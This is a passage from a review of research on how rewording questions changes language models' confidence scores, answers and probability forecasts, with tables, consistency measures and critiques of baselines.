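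Confidence fell by 0.058 on average. It fell on only 29% of questions, by an average of 0.185 on those questions. The reductions of up to 30% mentioned in the paper's introduction come from a different method, which adds text to the instructions. The largest average fall from synonym swaps for any one combination of model, dataset and way of asking was 0.174.

The way of asking for confidence made a large difference. These averages over the two models and three datasets are calculated from the individual results:

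| How the confidence is obtained | Average before | Average fall | Questions with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and number only | 0.84 | 0.035 | 10% |
| Number after step-by-step reasoning | 0.92 | 0.020 | 12% |
| Average over three sampled replies | 0.91 | 0.059 | 43% |
| Combined from a number for each step | 0.70 | 0.117 | 53% |

This is probably because the last two methods produce finer scores. Most swaps leave a single round number unchanged, so they give the search no guidance, but a score that combines several numbers changes when any of them does.

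Chance probably adds to the fall in confidence measured from three sampled replies. Their average varies even when the question stays the same, and the search keeps every drop, including accidental ones. The main results include no baseline from repeating the same question, so it's unclear how much of the 0.059 fall is due to wording.

Synonym swaps also changed the answer on 22% of the questions the model had originally answered correctly and on 35% of those it had got wrong. On true-or-false questions, changing a wrong answer normally makes it right. The search stopped as soon as the answer changed, so the average fall in confidence combines lower scores for the original answer with some scores for a new one. Obadinma and Zhu report that the largest changes in confidence occurred where the answer changed.

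With the first two ways of asking in the table, confidence fell by 0.059 when the search swapped words in the instructions and by only 0.028 when it swapped words in the question. This fits the earlier finding that stated confidence depends heavily on how the request for it is worded. But the search had more words to try in the instructions, and nearly half of the total fall came from one setting, in which Llama-3-8B's confidence dropped from 0.92 to 0.60.

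### What happens without the search

Obadinma and Zhu also tested a method that chooses at random between replacing a word with a synonym, swapping it with its neighbour and deleting it. The method keeps a change only if confidence falls, so it doesn't provide the missing baseline. Confidence fell by 0.076 on average, more than with the synonym search. The method also changed 42% of the right answers and 74% of the wrong ones, which is unsurprising because it can delete words from the question.

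This mixed method does allow a comparison with larger models, again calculated from the individual settings:

| Smaller or older model | Average fall | Larger or newer model | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.102 | Llama-3-70B | 0.047 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.051 | GPT-4o | 0.058 |

The paper gives an average of 0.066 for GPT-4o, but the values for its twelve settings average 0.058. The larger Llama was clearly steadier than the smaller one, but GPT-4o was no steadier than GPT-3.5-turbo. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for current ones.

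The paper also tests film reviews that other researchers had altered to make models misjudge whether a review is positive or negative. Nobody chose these alterations for their effect on confidence, so this is the closest the paper comes to a test without a search. Stated confidence fell by 0.028 on average over the same two models and four ways of asking, and by 0.05 at most. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 100% to about 86%, while its confidence fell by only 0.037. This steadiness is a fault, because a useful confidence score would have dropped along with accuracy.

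Deleting words gave a similar result. Obadinma and Zhu removed words from each question, starting with those that mattered most to the score. The more they removed, the more often the answers changed, but average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even when most of the question was gone. Some of that confidence may have come from the answer options, which stayed the same.

These results suggest that ordinary word changes move average stated confidence by a few hundredths, but none of them measures the effect of plain synonym swaps alone. The earlier result that synonym swaps can make a frozen probe fail is about ranking, so it can't be used to estimate how much stated confidence would shift.

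### When a synonym changes the question

All word-swap experiments are open to the objection that few synonyms are interchangeable. For example, replacing "largest" with its near-synonym "greatest" in "What is Australia's largest city?" leaves the question grammatical but makes the answer partly a matter of taste. If a model's confidence then falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the drop is reasonable, and it would be a mistake to count it as instability.

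Words with several senses cause worse errors. "Capital" can mean a seat of government or a large letter, and "uppercase" is a synonym only in the second sense. If "uppercase" replaces "capital" in "What is the capital of Australia?", the answer is no longer Canberra. The synonym search checked that both words were nouns, but that check would not exclude this swap.

Obadinma and Zhu compared each altered question with the original using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and rejected any whose similarity was below 80%. Two sentences that differ by one word usually have similar embeddings, even if that word changes the answer. Lowering the threshold made the search only slightly more effective. Changes of meaning may contribute little to the results, or the original threshold may already have let most of them through.

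Swaps that change a question's meaning are a bigger problem when rewordings are chosen by searching for the largest change in confidence. If 5% of candidate swaps change the meaning and those swaps lower confidence most, the search will select them far more than 5% of the time. A filter that works well enough for random rewordings may therefore be too weak for rewordings found by search.

### Rewording the fact that matters most

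The legal experiment by Fluri and colleagues avoids much of this difficulty. They tested a system that reads the facts of a case and estimates the probability that the state violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Its decision changes at a probability of 0.5. The system adds a trained classifier, much like a trained probe, to a version of BERT, an older language model that encodes text but does not write answers.

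GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrased one fact in each of 500 cases, and the researchers checked by hand that the meaning was the same. They picked either a random fact or, in a second condition, the fact given the most weight by the classifier's final attention layer. They did not try many paraphrases of the fact and keep the most damaging one, so there was less opportunity to select faulty paraphrases.

With a random fact, the classifier's decision flipped in only a few cases, all with an original probability close to 0.5. With the most heavily weighted fact, half of the "no violation" decisions changed to "violation", while only 7% of the "violation" decisions changed to "no violation".

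Random variation alone would not normally produce such lopsided results unless the "no violation" scores were much closer to 0.5. Fluri and colleagues interpret the results as a strong bias towards predicting violations. Alternatively, the classifier may have learned from court documents and reacted to both the changed words and GPT-3.5-turbo's style. Either way, it treated two descriptions of the same event differently.

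The random condition doesn't quite match everyday use, though, because it changed one fact in a long list, usually not the most heavily weighted one. A lawyer who summarises the whole case in new words will reword that fact too. For long texts, the effect of an ordinary full rewrite may therefore be closer to the searched result than to the random one.

Fluri and colleagues found a similar contrast in chess, where a guided search made large changes more common but not small ones. They rotated boards without pawns, which should not change a position's value. On a scale from −1 to 1, a strong chess program's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 for 0.05% of randomly generated positions and for 0.2% to 0.5% of positions from the guided search. Changes above 0.05 were less common in the guided search, at about 9% compared with 15%. The next section covers their tests of probability forecasts.

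### Paraphrases trained to cause wrong answers

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to paraphrase whole questions rather than swap single words. They rewarded it when a paraphrase kept the question's meaning, differed from the other candidates and made a question-answering model answer incorrectly. They then tested other models on paraphrases of questions that each model had answered correctly in the original wording.

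The experiments measured changes in the answer, not in confidence. Only a few case studies looked at confidence, using the probability of an answer's first token at successive layers of the model. In these, the model increasingly favoured the correct answer in the later layers when given the original wording, but favoured a wrong one when given the paraphrase. A few chosen examples can't show how much confidence changes in general.

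The table gives the share of originally correct answers that became wrong on SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions. The last column gives the calculated share for five paraphrases, assuming that every question is equally fragile and each paraphrase fails independently.

| Model | One paraphrase | At least one of five | Expected for five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 71% | 88% |
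| Qwen2.5-32B | 35% | 71% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% | 50% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 26% | 41% |

Taking the worst of five paraphrases more than doubled GPT-5's failure rate, but the rate was still well below the expected 41%, so failures cluster on certain questions. In DeepSeek-R1 the clustering is so strong that many of the affected questions must fail under most paraphrases. Some of them might also have failed if the researchers had repeated the original question unchanged, which is another reason to include a repeat baseline.

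To check the meaning, Yu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 reject any paraphrase that added a condition, changed a key fact or asked for something else. A rejected paraphrase did not count as a failure. Because training rewarded paraphrases that passed this same check, the generator could have learned to exploit its mistakes. The researchers therefore repeated the check on TruthfulQA with other judges:

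| Judge | Paraphrases accepted |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% |
| Kimi-K2 | 84% |
| People (sample of 100 questions) | 83% |

The rates are close, and the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and the human annotators is within sampling error. Even a few bad paraphrases could still matter for GPT-5, the strongest model, because it failed on only 6% of single paraphrases on TruthfulQA. A paraphrase that changes the question is especially likely to produce an answer that doesn't match the reference. For models with failure rates above 40%, bad paraphrases could explain only a small part of the failures.

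The harmful paraphrases had little in common. On average they were slightly longer and had somewhat more complex grammar than the harmless ones, and they turned verbs into nouns less often. But the two groups overlapped so much in length and complexity that neither feature would reliably identify a harmful paraphrase. Yu and colleagues also found that harmful paraphrases moved the combined embedding of question and answer further from the original. This is partly because the embedding includes the answer, which had changed.

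The special training was largely unnecessary. On TruthfulQA, single paraphrases written by an untrained DeepSeek-V3 caused Qwen2.5-7B to fail on 51% of the questions it had answered correctly, compared with 46% for the trained generator. The prompt asked for confusing constructions such as double negatives and nested clauses, so these were not ordinary paraphrases.

Much more conservative paraphrases still changed many answers. Qwen3-8B, which tends to write near-copies even under that prompt, reworded each question from SimpleQuestions up to eight times and then answered its own versions. It was right under at least one wording for 41% of the questions, but under every wording for only 11%. Fine-tuning on the harmful paraphrases with their correct answers made it more consistent, raising the share it got right under every wording to 19%, but lowered the share it got right under at least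 one to 36%.

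## Probability forecasts for reworded questions about the future

Yu and colleagues needed questions with known answers because they counted a paraphrase as harmful only if it produced a wrong answer. Questions about the future have no known answers, but a model should still give the same probability to two wordings of the same question. If it gives 0.3 for one wording and 0.5 for the other, researchers can tell before the outcome is known that at least one forecast is inaccurate.

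Forecasts also avoid two difficulties from earlier sections. A yes-or-no forecast always gives the probability of the same event, so rewording can't change which answer the score refers to, as it can when a model switches from "Canberra" to "Sydney". Nobody has to mark the answers, so the results can't be affected by the strict marking that Hua and colleagues blamed for much apparent sensitivity. The forecasts below are all stated confidences, since the model writes a number.

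### Four wordings of 104 questions

Fluri and colleagues took 104 questions from Autocast, a dataset of forecasting questions. They used GPT-4 to write three paraphrases of each and removed invalid ones by hand. They then tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, giving each model one worked example and asking it to consider several views before writing a single probability. To reduce random variation, they ran each wording three times at temperature 0, or six times at 0.5, and took the median probability.

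They recorded the largest gap between the four wordings of each question:

| Model | Temperature | Mean largest gap | Questions with a gap above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 0.21 | 30.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.5 | 0.16 | 22.1% |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0.13 | 12.5% |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 14.4% |

The gaps at temperature 0 imply an underlying spread of about 0.10 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.06 for GPT-4, using the rough conversion given earlier for four wordings. Two randomly chosen wordings would then differ by about 0.11 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.07 for GPT-4. Xia and colleagues found a spread of only 0.014 for stated confidence in factual answers, but they reworded the instruction to answer, not the question.

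Both models usually answer in multiples of 5%. Rounding can therefore create a gap of up to 0.05 between two nearly equal estimates, which is too small to explain most of these results.

To measure how much forecasts vary by chance, Fluri and colleagues submitted the same wording of each question four times instead of four paraphrases. GPT-3.5-turbo's forecasts differed by more than 0.2 on 6% of questions, compared with about 30% for paraphrases. They conclude that chance accounts for less than 20% of these large gaps. They published no such baseline for GPT-4, which had large gaps on 12.5% of paraphrased questions. If its baseline were also 6%, chance would account for about half of those gaps. A steadier model would presumably have a lower baseline, but without the measurement it is hard to say how many of GPT-4's large gaps come from the wording.

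Some paraphrases may also have changed the question. One original question is whether armed conflicts between the United States and China will lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050, but the threshold in a published paraphrase is "no less than 100 casualties". Casualties often include the wounded, so a somewhat higher probability would be reasonable. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some invalid paraphrases. They also suspect that GPT-4 may find its own paraphrases easier to handle than other people's, which would instead make its figures too favourable.

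### Asking the model to restate the question first

If a model converted all four wordings into the same standard question before answering, its forecasts should vary only as much as they do when one wording is repeated. Fluri and colleagues tried this by telling the model to write a short, simple paraphrase that kept all the relevant information, then answer the paraphrase. They also tried a prompt that told the model to write the opposite question and check that the two probabilities added up to 1.

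The table gives the share of questions with a gap above 0.2 between paraphrases:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo, temp. 0 | GPT-3.5-turbo, temp. 0.5 | GPT-4, temp. 0 | GPT-4, temp. 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.8% | 22.1% | 12.5% | 14.4% |
| Restate the question | 37.5% | 18.3% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Consider the opposite | 41.3% | 26.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |

Restating the question didn't clearly help. The rise from 12.5% to 14.4% amounts to two of the 104 questions. According to Fluri and colleagues, the models often failed to produce the same restatement from different wordings, and the complicated instructions probably made the forecasts worse. The original wording also stays in the prompt, so it can still influence the forecast even when the restatements match. A stronger test would use two separate calls, one to rewrite the question and one to make a forecast from only the rewritten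 version. Fluri and colleagues think a better prompt probably exists.

Having GPT-4 consider the opposite question reduced the inconsistency this method was meant to address. At temperature 0, the share of questions on which the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. The gaps between paraphrases did not shrink at that temperature, so training or prompting a model to follow one consistency rule may do little to make it follow others.

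### A measure based on betting

The difference between two forecasts is 0.10 whether the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.60 or from 0.01 to 0.11, although the second change multiplies it by eleven. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) instead measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it regardless of the outcome.

Suppose a model gives an event probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under another, and treats these as the prices of two bets. A trader can move either price to a new value $r$. Under the logarithmic rule that Paleka and colleagues use, moving a price from $p$ to $r$ earns the trader $\log(r/p)$ if the event happens and $\log\frac{1-r}{1-p}$ if it doesn't. (A negative value is a loss.) This rule keeps the profit finite, whereas with fixed prices the trader could make unlimited profit by buying the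 cheaper bet and selling the more expensive one.

Because both wordings describe the same event, both bets have the same outcome. The trader moves both prices to a common value $r$ and earns

$$2\log r - \log p - \log q \quad\text{if the event happens,}$$

$$2\log(1-r) - \log(1-p) - \log(1-q) \quad\text{if it does not.}$$

A higher $r$ raises the first amount and lowers the second. The guaranteed profit is therefore greatest where the two are equal, which gives

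$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \sqrt{\frac{pq}{(1-p)(1-q)}}, \qquad r = \frac{\sqrt{pq}}{\sqrt{pq}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}}$$

Putting this $r$ into the first profit cancels the $\log p$ and $\log q$ terms and leaves

$$V(p,q) = -2\log\left(\sqrt{pq}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\right)$$

If $p = q$, the bracket equals 1 and the profit is zero. For forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4, the best common price is 0.555, and the trader makes 0.095 whether or not the event happens.

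Paleka and colleagues count a pair as inconsistent if $V$ is at least 0.01. Two examples show what this threshold means:

- For 0.50 and 0.60, the square roots are √0.30 = 0.5477 and √0.20 = 0.4472. They add up to 0.9949, so $V$ = 0.010.
- For 0.02 and 0.06, they are √0.0012 = 0.0346 and √0.9212 = 0.9598. They add up to 0.9944, so $V$ = 0.011.

A gap of 0.04 near the end of the scale thus counts slightly more than a gap of 0.10 in the middle. For small gaps, $V$ is roughly $(p-q)^2 / 4m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the midpoint of the two forecasts. The next table gives the lowest second forecast, in whole percentage points, at which a pair fails:

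| First forecast | Second forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

At the very end of the scale, the difference between 0 and 0.01 is enough. Whether this standard is too strict depends on how the forecasts are used. For an insurer, a forecast of 0.06 instead of 0.02 triples the expected cost of a claim, while software that acts only on forecasts above 0.8 would treat both the same way.

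The formula extends to $n$ wordings with forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_n$:

$$V = -n\log\left[\Bigl(\prod_i p_i\Bigr)^{1/n} + \Bigl(\prod_i (1-p_i)\Bigr)^{1/n}\right]$$

The best common price is then the average of the forecasts on the log-odds scale, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

### How often pairs of paraphrases fail

Fluri and colleagues used one-sentence questions. Paleka and colleagues gave the models a title, a resolution date and detailed criteria for deciding the outcome, which should make the questions less ambiguous. GPT-4o rewrote the questions, and another language model call checked that the versions were equivalent. Some questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and language models wrote others from news articles. All of these questions had resolved by the end of August 2024, after the models' training data ended. A separate set covers events up to 2028.

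The study tested 15 combinations of model and prompt but prints paraphrase results for only three of them, leaving the rest to its supplementary data:

| Model | Questions | Average $V$ | Pairs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Forecasting sites | 0.07 | 56% |
| o1-mini | News | 0.06 | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | News | 0.013 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, with step-by-step reasoning | Events up to 2028 | 0.014 | 37% |

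An average of 0.07 is the score for a pair of forecasts such as 0.37 and 0.63, and 0.014 is the score for a pair of about 0.44 and 0.56. Typical pairs were probably closer together, because $V$ grows with the square of the gap and a few reversals can raise the average a lot. These failure rates can't be compared with the 12.5% for GPT-4 in the earlier experiment, which counted a question only if its forecasts differed by more than 0.2.

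OpenAI trained o1-mini to reason at length before answering, yet on the news questions it failed about twice as often as GPT-4o-mini. That is surprising, but it isn't good evidence that reasoning makes forecasts less consistent. The two are different models, and they had different prompts: GPT-4o-mini had to reply with a number and nothing else, while o1-mini wrote out its reasoning and GPT-4o-mini then extracted the probability. (The next section covers experiments that switch reasoning on and off in one model.)

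The bigger gap in the evidence is that Paleka and colleagues did not measure how much each model's answers vary when the question stays the same. Their second measure does allow for chance. It flags a pair of forecasts that differ by more than the random error normally expected from a forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and reports how often the event occurs. For probabilities near 0.5, the limit is a difference of about 0.09. By this measure, o1-mini failed on 61% of pairs from the forecasting sites and 56% of those from the news. But the researchers chose the figure of 400 to match the betting threshold, not to reflect each model's own variation, so some unknown part of o1-mini's failures would have occurred without any rewording.

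### Why averaging need not produce consistency

One remedy is to average the forecasts over several wordings. Paleka and colleagues built a system that paraphrases each question, gets forecasts for both versions and returns the common price $r$ from the derivation above.

Averaging forecasts over paraphrases does not necessarily make them agree. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to wording A, 0.6 to its paraphrase B, and 0.7 to C, the system's paraphrase of B. If a user submits A, the system averages A and B and returns 0.55. If the user submits B, it averages B and C and returns 0.65. The gap between A and B is still 0.10. To close it, the system would have to average over the same set of wordings whichever one the user typed. This is difficult for the same reason as converting questions to a standard form, because the system would have to get the same result from different wordings.

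Repeating the procedure makes the forecasts for A and B share more of the same wordings. In the second round, the system averages its own averages on the log-odds scale. The forecast for A then has weights of ¼ on A, ½ on B and ¼ on C, and the forecast for B has the same weights on B, C and the next paraphrase, D. Random ups and downs cancel out over the rounds, but if every new paraphrase raises the log-odds by the same amount, the gap between A and B stays the same after any number of rounds. Paleka and colleagues prove that the inconsistency disappears in the limit if the forecasts for successive paraphrases settle on a value strictly between 0 and 1.

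With GPT-4o-mini on the news questions, the method worked well:

| Rounds of averaging | Average $V$ | Pairs that failed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 27% | 0.185 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 22% | 0.176 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 11% | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 6% | 0.174 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 3% | 0.175 |

Averaging could therefore remove most of the scatter between paraphrases. Accuracy improved a little in the first round and hardly changed afterwards, while the number of inconsistent pairs kept falling. The improvement in consistency didn't carry over to more complex rules. One such rule is that the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, must equal the probability of both P and Q. GPT-4o-mini broke that rule in 88% of cases before averaging and 95% after four rounds.

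### Consistent forecasts and accurate forecasts

If consistent forecasters were also accurate, researchers could use paraphrases to judge forecasts years before the events. Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's average $V$ on paraphrases with its Brier score. The correlation was 0.57 on questions from the forecasting sites, so less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. On the news questions it was only 0.13. With their second measure, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.24.

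The correlations exclude forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, so each uses at most 14 forecasters, several of which are the same model with different prompts. For 14 independent forecasters, the 95% interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.85 for the first correlation and from −0.43 to 0.62 for the second. There are too few forecasters to tell whether the two sets of questions really differ, or whether paraphrase consistency predicts accuracy on the news questions.

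Some of the link between paraphrase consistency and forecasting accuracy may simply reflect that better models do better at everything. The error rate on the MMLU exam questions had a correlation of 0.55 with the Brier score on questions from the forecasting sites, almost the same as paraphrase consistency had, and 0.38 on the news questions. The rule about P and Q had much higher correlations, 0.92 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 on the news questions.

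Paraphrase consistency is probably a weaker guide because a forecaster can achieve it without any knowledge. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question has a $V$ of zero on every pair and a Brier score of 0.25, like the constant score that Xia and colleagues simulated. Most models don't do this, but one whose forecasts all fall between 0.4 and 0.6 will also have small gaps, much as Platt scaling made scores look robust.

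Consistency and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. When Paleka and colleagues averaged over negated questions as well as paraphrases, four rounds reduced GPT-4o-mini's consistency failures on paraphrases from 27% to 2%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.202. A large gap between the forecasts for two wordings still shows that they cannot both be right, but a small gap is little evidence that either one is.

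### Forecasting systems of 2025 and 2026

Newer forecasting systems search the web and weigh evidence before giving a probability. Several studies have tested these systems for properties similar to paraphrase consistency.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 retrieved news articles and asked it for the probabilities of events from May to July 2026. They tested whether its probabilities added up to 1 for an event and its opposite and for a complete set of alternatives, and whether it gave a broader event at least as high a probability as a narrower one. They did not test paraphrases. The squared error for opposites was 0.047. If that is the mean squared distance from a total of 1, the typical miss was about 0.22, though squaring gives large misses extra weight. Paraphrases might well produce smaller errors, because an opposite question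 also requires the model to subtract its estimate from 1.

Random variation between runs caused a substantial part of this inconsistency. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten independent runs of each question, violations fell by 42% for opposites and sets of alternatives combined, and by 53% for broader and narrower events.

They then trained a smaller model to read the forecasts for related questions together, with the reasoning behind each, and revise them. This removed 82% to 90% of the violations, depending on the rule, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. Fluri and colleagues, by contrast, prompted the model with one wording at a time.

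Forecasts can become consistent without becoming better. Among the comparison methods, an untrained language model made the forecasts fully consistent but worsened their Brier score by 4.0%. Mathematically adjusting the forecasts to a fully consistent set improved the score by 2.8%.

Newer evidence on calibration is more encouraging. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports small calibration errors for many models on more than 1,300 prediction-market events. A well-calibrated model can still give the same event different probabilities when the question is reworded.

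*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) provides a baseline for how much one recent system's forecasts vary when a question is repeated without rewording. It reports five runs of a forecasting agent on 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation for each question averaged 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and was below 0.10 for at least 94% of questions. The paper calls these forecasts highly stable.

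The agent's repeated forecasts for an identical question are stable enough for many uses, but their variation is large compared with the effects of wording. Their standard deviation is 0.041, so the lowest and highest of four runs would typically differ by roughly 0.09. Running four paraphrases once each could therefore produce a gap that large even if the wording had no effect. By comparison, GPT-4's mean gap across four paraphrases was 0.13, and each of its forecasts was already a median of several runs.

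The agent also reworded its own evidence from run to run. It might describe a share price's pull towards an option's strike price as "expiration-day 320 strike magnet" in one run and "pinning at the 320 threshold on expiry" in another. A language model grouped these descriptions by meaning, and the experimenters compared the likelihood ratios the agent assigned, which determine how far each factor moves the forecast. The ratios moved the forecast in a consistent direction for 86% of factors with GPT-5.4 and 88% with GPT-5.4-mini. The inconsistencies can't be attributed to wording alone, because the agent may also have found different evidence in different runs.

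## Sampled answers to reworded problems, by model size, tuning and reasoning

Sampled confidence is the share of repeated answers that agree, so it depends on variation between runs. In studies of reworded forecasts, that variation makes the effect of rewording harder to measure. Any comparison of sampled confidence between wordings therefore has to separate the effect of the wording from chance.

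### Chance and wording in one score

Suppose a model answers a problem ten times under each of two wordings, and gives 240 nine times under the first and five times under the second. Its sampled confidence in 240 has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, but this drop could be due to chance. Randomly dividing the same 20 answers into two groups of ten would produce a split at least this uneven about 14% of the time. If the model instead answered 40 times under each wording, and 240 made up 36 of the first 40 answers and 20 of the second 40, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

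Let $p_m$ be the share that the model would reach under wording $m$ with unlimited samples. With $n$ samples per wording, the variance of the observed shares is

$$\text{Var}(\text{observed}) = \text{Var}_m(p_m) + \frac{1}{n}\,\overline{p_m(1-p_m)}$$

where $\text{Var}_m(p_m)$ comes from the wording and the rest from chance. In the example, the shares 0.9 and 0.5 have a variance of 0.08 (dividing by $M-1$). The chance part is about 0.019, the average of 0.9 × 0.1 / 9 and 0.5 × 0.5 / 9, where dividing by 9 instead of 10 corrects for the small sample. That leaves 0.061 for the wording, or a spread of 0.25, though two wordings are far too few for a reliable estimate.

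The spread caused by chance shrinks slowly as the number of samples grows. If a model gives a particular answer half the time, chance alone produces a spread of 0.16 in its sampled confidence with ten samples per wording, 0.08 with forty and 0.05 with a hundred. Scoring whichever answer is most common also biases confidence upward. A model evenly split between two answers then gets an average sampled confidence of 0.62 from ten samples instead of 0.5.

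With only one answer per wording, nobody can separate the two parts. Compare two imaginary models that each get 70% of their answers right over ten wordings:

| Model | Same wording twice: both right or both wrong | Two different wordings: both right or both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time under every wording | 58% | 58% |
| Always right under seven wordings, always wrong under three | 100% | 53% |

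Suppose one model has a 70% chance of answering correctly on each of ten wordings of a question, while another is always right on seven of them and always wrong on the other three. With one answer per wording, both models get about seven right and three wrong, so the results can't separate the effect of rewording from random variation between runs. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance in test results into parts for question, wording and run, but it used only one run per wording and therefore treats the wording part as an upper bound.

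The choice of prompt and repeated sampling can each explain a substantial share of the variance in a model's output. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in output quality and repeated sampling explained 11%. For output quantity, the prompt explained 4% and repeated sampling 34%.

### Forty answers before and after a paraphrase

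In *Paraphrase and Solve*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) came close to measuring sampled confidence under rewording. They had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase school mathematics word problems from the GSM8K dataset, then solve the original and the paraphrase 40 times each, with some randomness. For each version, they recorded the solve rate, the share of the 40 answers that were correct, which equals the sampled confidence in the correct answer.

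The solve rate rose by more than 25 percentage points for 11.7% of the paraphrases and fell by more than 25 points for 13%. Chance would produce changes that large on at most about 2% of problems, even if every solve rate were near 50%, so the paraphrases must have caused most of them.

A model can give different answers with high sampled confidence when a problem is reworded. In one problem, Jenna has 4 roommates and a monthly electricity bill of $100, and the task is to find how much each roommate pays per year. The model answered 300 in 80% of its attempts, dividing the cost by four, and gave the correct answer of 240 in 15%. When the problem was reworded so that Jenna "shares an apartment with 4 other people", 95% of the answers were 240. Software that accepts answers with a sampled confidence of 0.8 or more would have accepted 300 for the first wording and 240 for the second.

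The paraphrase in that example makes it clearer that five people share the bill. Other paraphrases make a problem less clear. One problem about cupcakes originally says that each person gets 2, but its paraphrase says only that everyone gets an equal amount. The solve rate fell from 0.80 to 0.25, and the most common answer became half the correct one. Zhou and colleagues did not check that paraphrases kept the meaning, so part of the effect comes from paraphrases that changed the question.

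When a paraphrase lowered the solve rate, the answers usually scattered over more values instead of settling on one wrong value, so sampled confidence tended to fall with accuracy, as it should. Stated confidence tracked accuracy much less well in Obadinma and Zhu's tests, where it hardly changed when altered film reviews made a model less accurate.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated the spread in each problem's solve rate over nine wordings. With paraphrases modelled on examples that had helped before, the spread on GSM8K was 16 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10 for GPT-4. On mathematics questions from the MMLU exams it was 16 and 21, so GPT-4 was steadier only on the easier GSM8K problems. Chance may account for much of these spreads, because the main experiment used 40 samples per problem, five for each of eight paraphrases. If the spreads were calculated from those samples, chance alone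 could contribute up to 22 points.

### One answer per wording

In a newer paper, *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made matched comparisons of model size and reasoning. They tested 13 models, including six sizes of Qwen-3 with its thinking mode on and off. In thinking mode, the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The questions included 989 problems from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

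They made the paraphrases in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question, following either a tip about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or a request for a tone, such as formal or casual.
2. A filter removed versions that shared 80% or more of their words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the original and the new version asked the same thing.
4. A separate model tested whether each version implied the other.

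An average of 8.4 paraphrases per GSM8K problem were kept. People checked a sample of pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict on 92.4% of those from GSM8K and 94.6% of those from MATH-500.

Each model then answered every wording once, always choosing the likeliest token. For mathematics, Faghih and colleagues labelled each answer correct or incorrect and calculated three measures:

- The mismatch rate is the share of problems on which the label for the original wording differs from the most common label across the paraphrases.
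- The mode share is the share of wordings that received the most common label, averaged over problems.
- The entropy shows how evenly the labels are divided. If $P^l$ is the share of $k$ wordings with label $l$, it is $-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_l P^l \log P^l$.

If a model solves a problem under seven of ten wordings, the mode share is 0.7 and the entropy is 0.27. This is close to the maximum for two labels over ten wordings, which is 0.30 because the formula divides by the logarithm of the number of wordings. The smallest Qwen-3 had an entropy of 0.16 on GSM8K, about half of that maximum.

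All three measures pool one answer from each wording. Because no wording is repeated, there is no baseline for how much answers vary without rewording, and the mode share is not a sampled confidence in the sense used here. Faghih and colleagues always chose the most likely token to rule out sampling noise, but some models' answers vary between identical runs even at temperature 0.

A mismatch rate can't be converted into a spread either. Like any rate of changed answers, it misses changes in confidence that leave the answer the same. It can also exaggerate small changes, because the model's choice may flip when the probability of the correct answer falls only from 0.51 to 0.49.

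### Size and thinking mode on mathematics

On MATH-500, larger models and thinking models generally had fewer mismatches. The mode share in this table counts different wrong numbers as different answers, so it is closer to sampled confidence, which measures agreement among answers. Each cell gives the figure with thinking off, then on.

| Qwen-3 size | Accuracy, original wording | Mismatch rate | Mode share of numerical answers |
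|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 58.9% → 90.3% | 23.3% → 11.5% | 0.74 → 0.92 |
| 1.7 billion | 80.7% → 98.4% | 11.9% → 1.6% | 0.85 → 0.98 |
| 4 billion | 90.5% → 99.3% | 7.3% → 3.0% | 0.92 → 0.99 |
| 8 billion | 81.1% → 100% | 8.4% → 2.2% | 0.92 → 0.98 |
| 14 billion | 94.4% → 99.3% | 5.6% → 2.9% | 0.95 → 0.98 |
| 32 billion | 92.5% → 100% | 6.2% → 2.1% | 0.94 → 0.98 |

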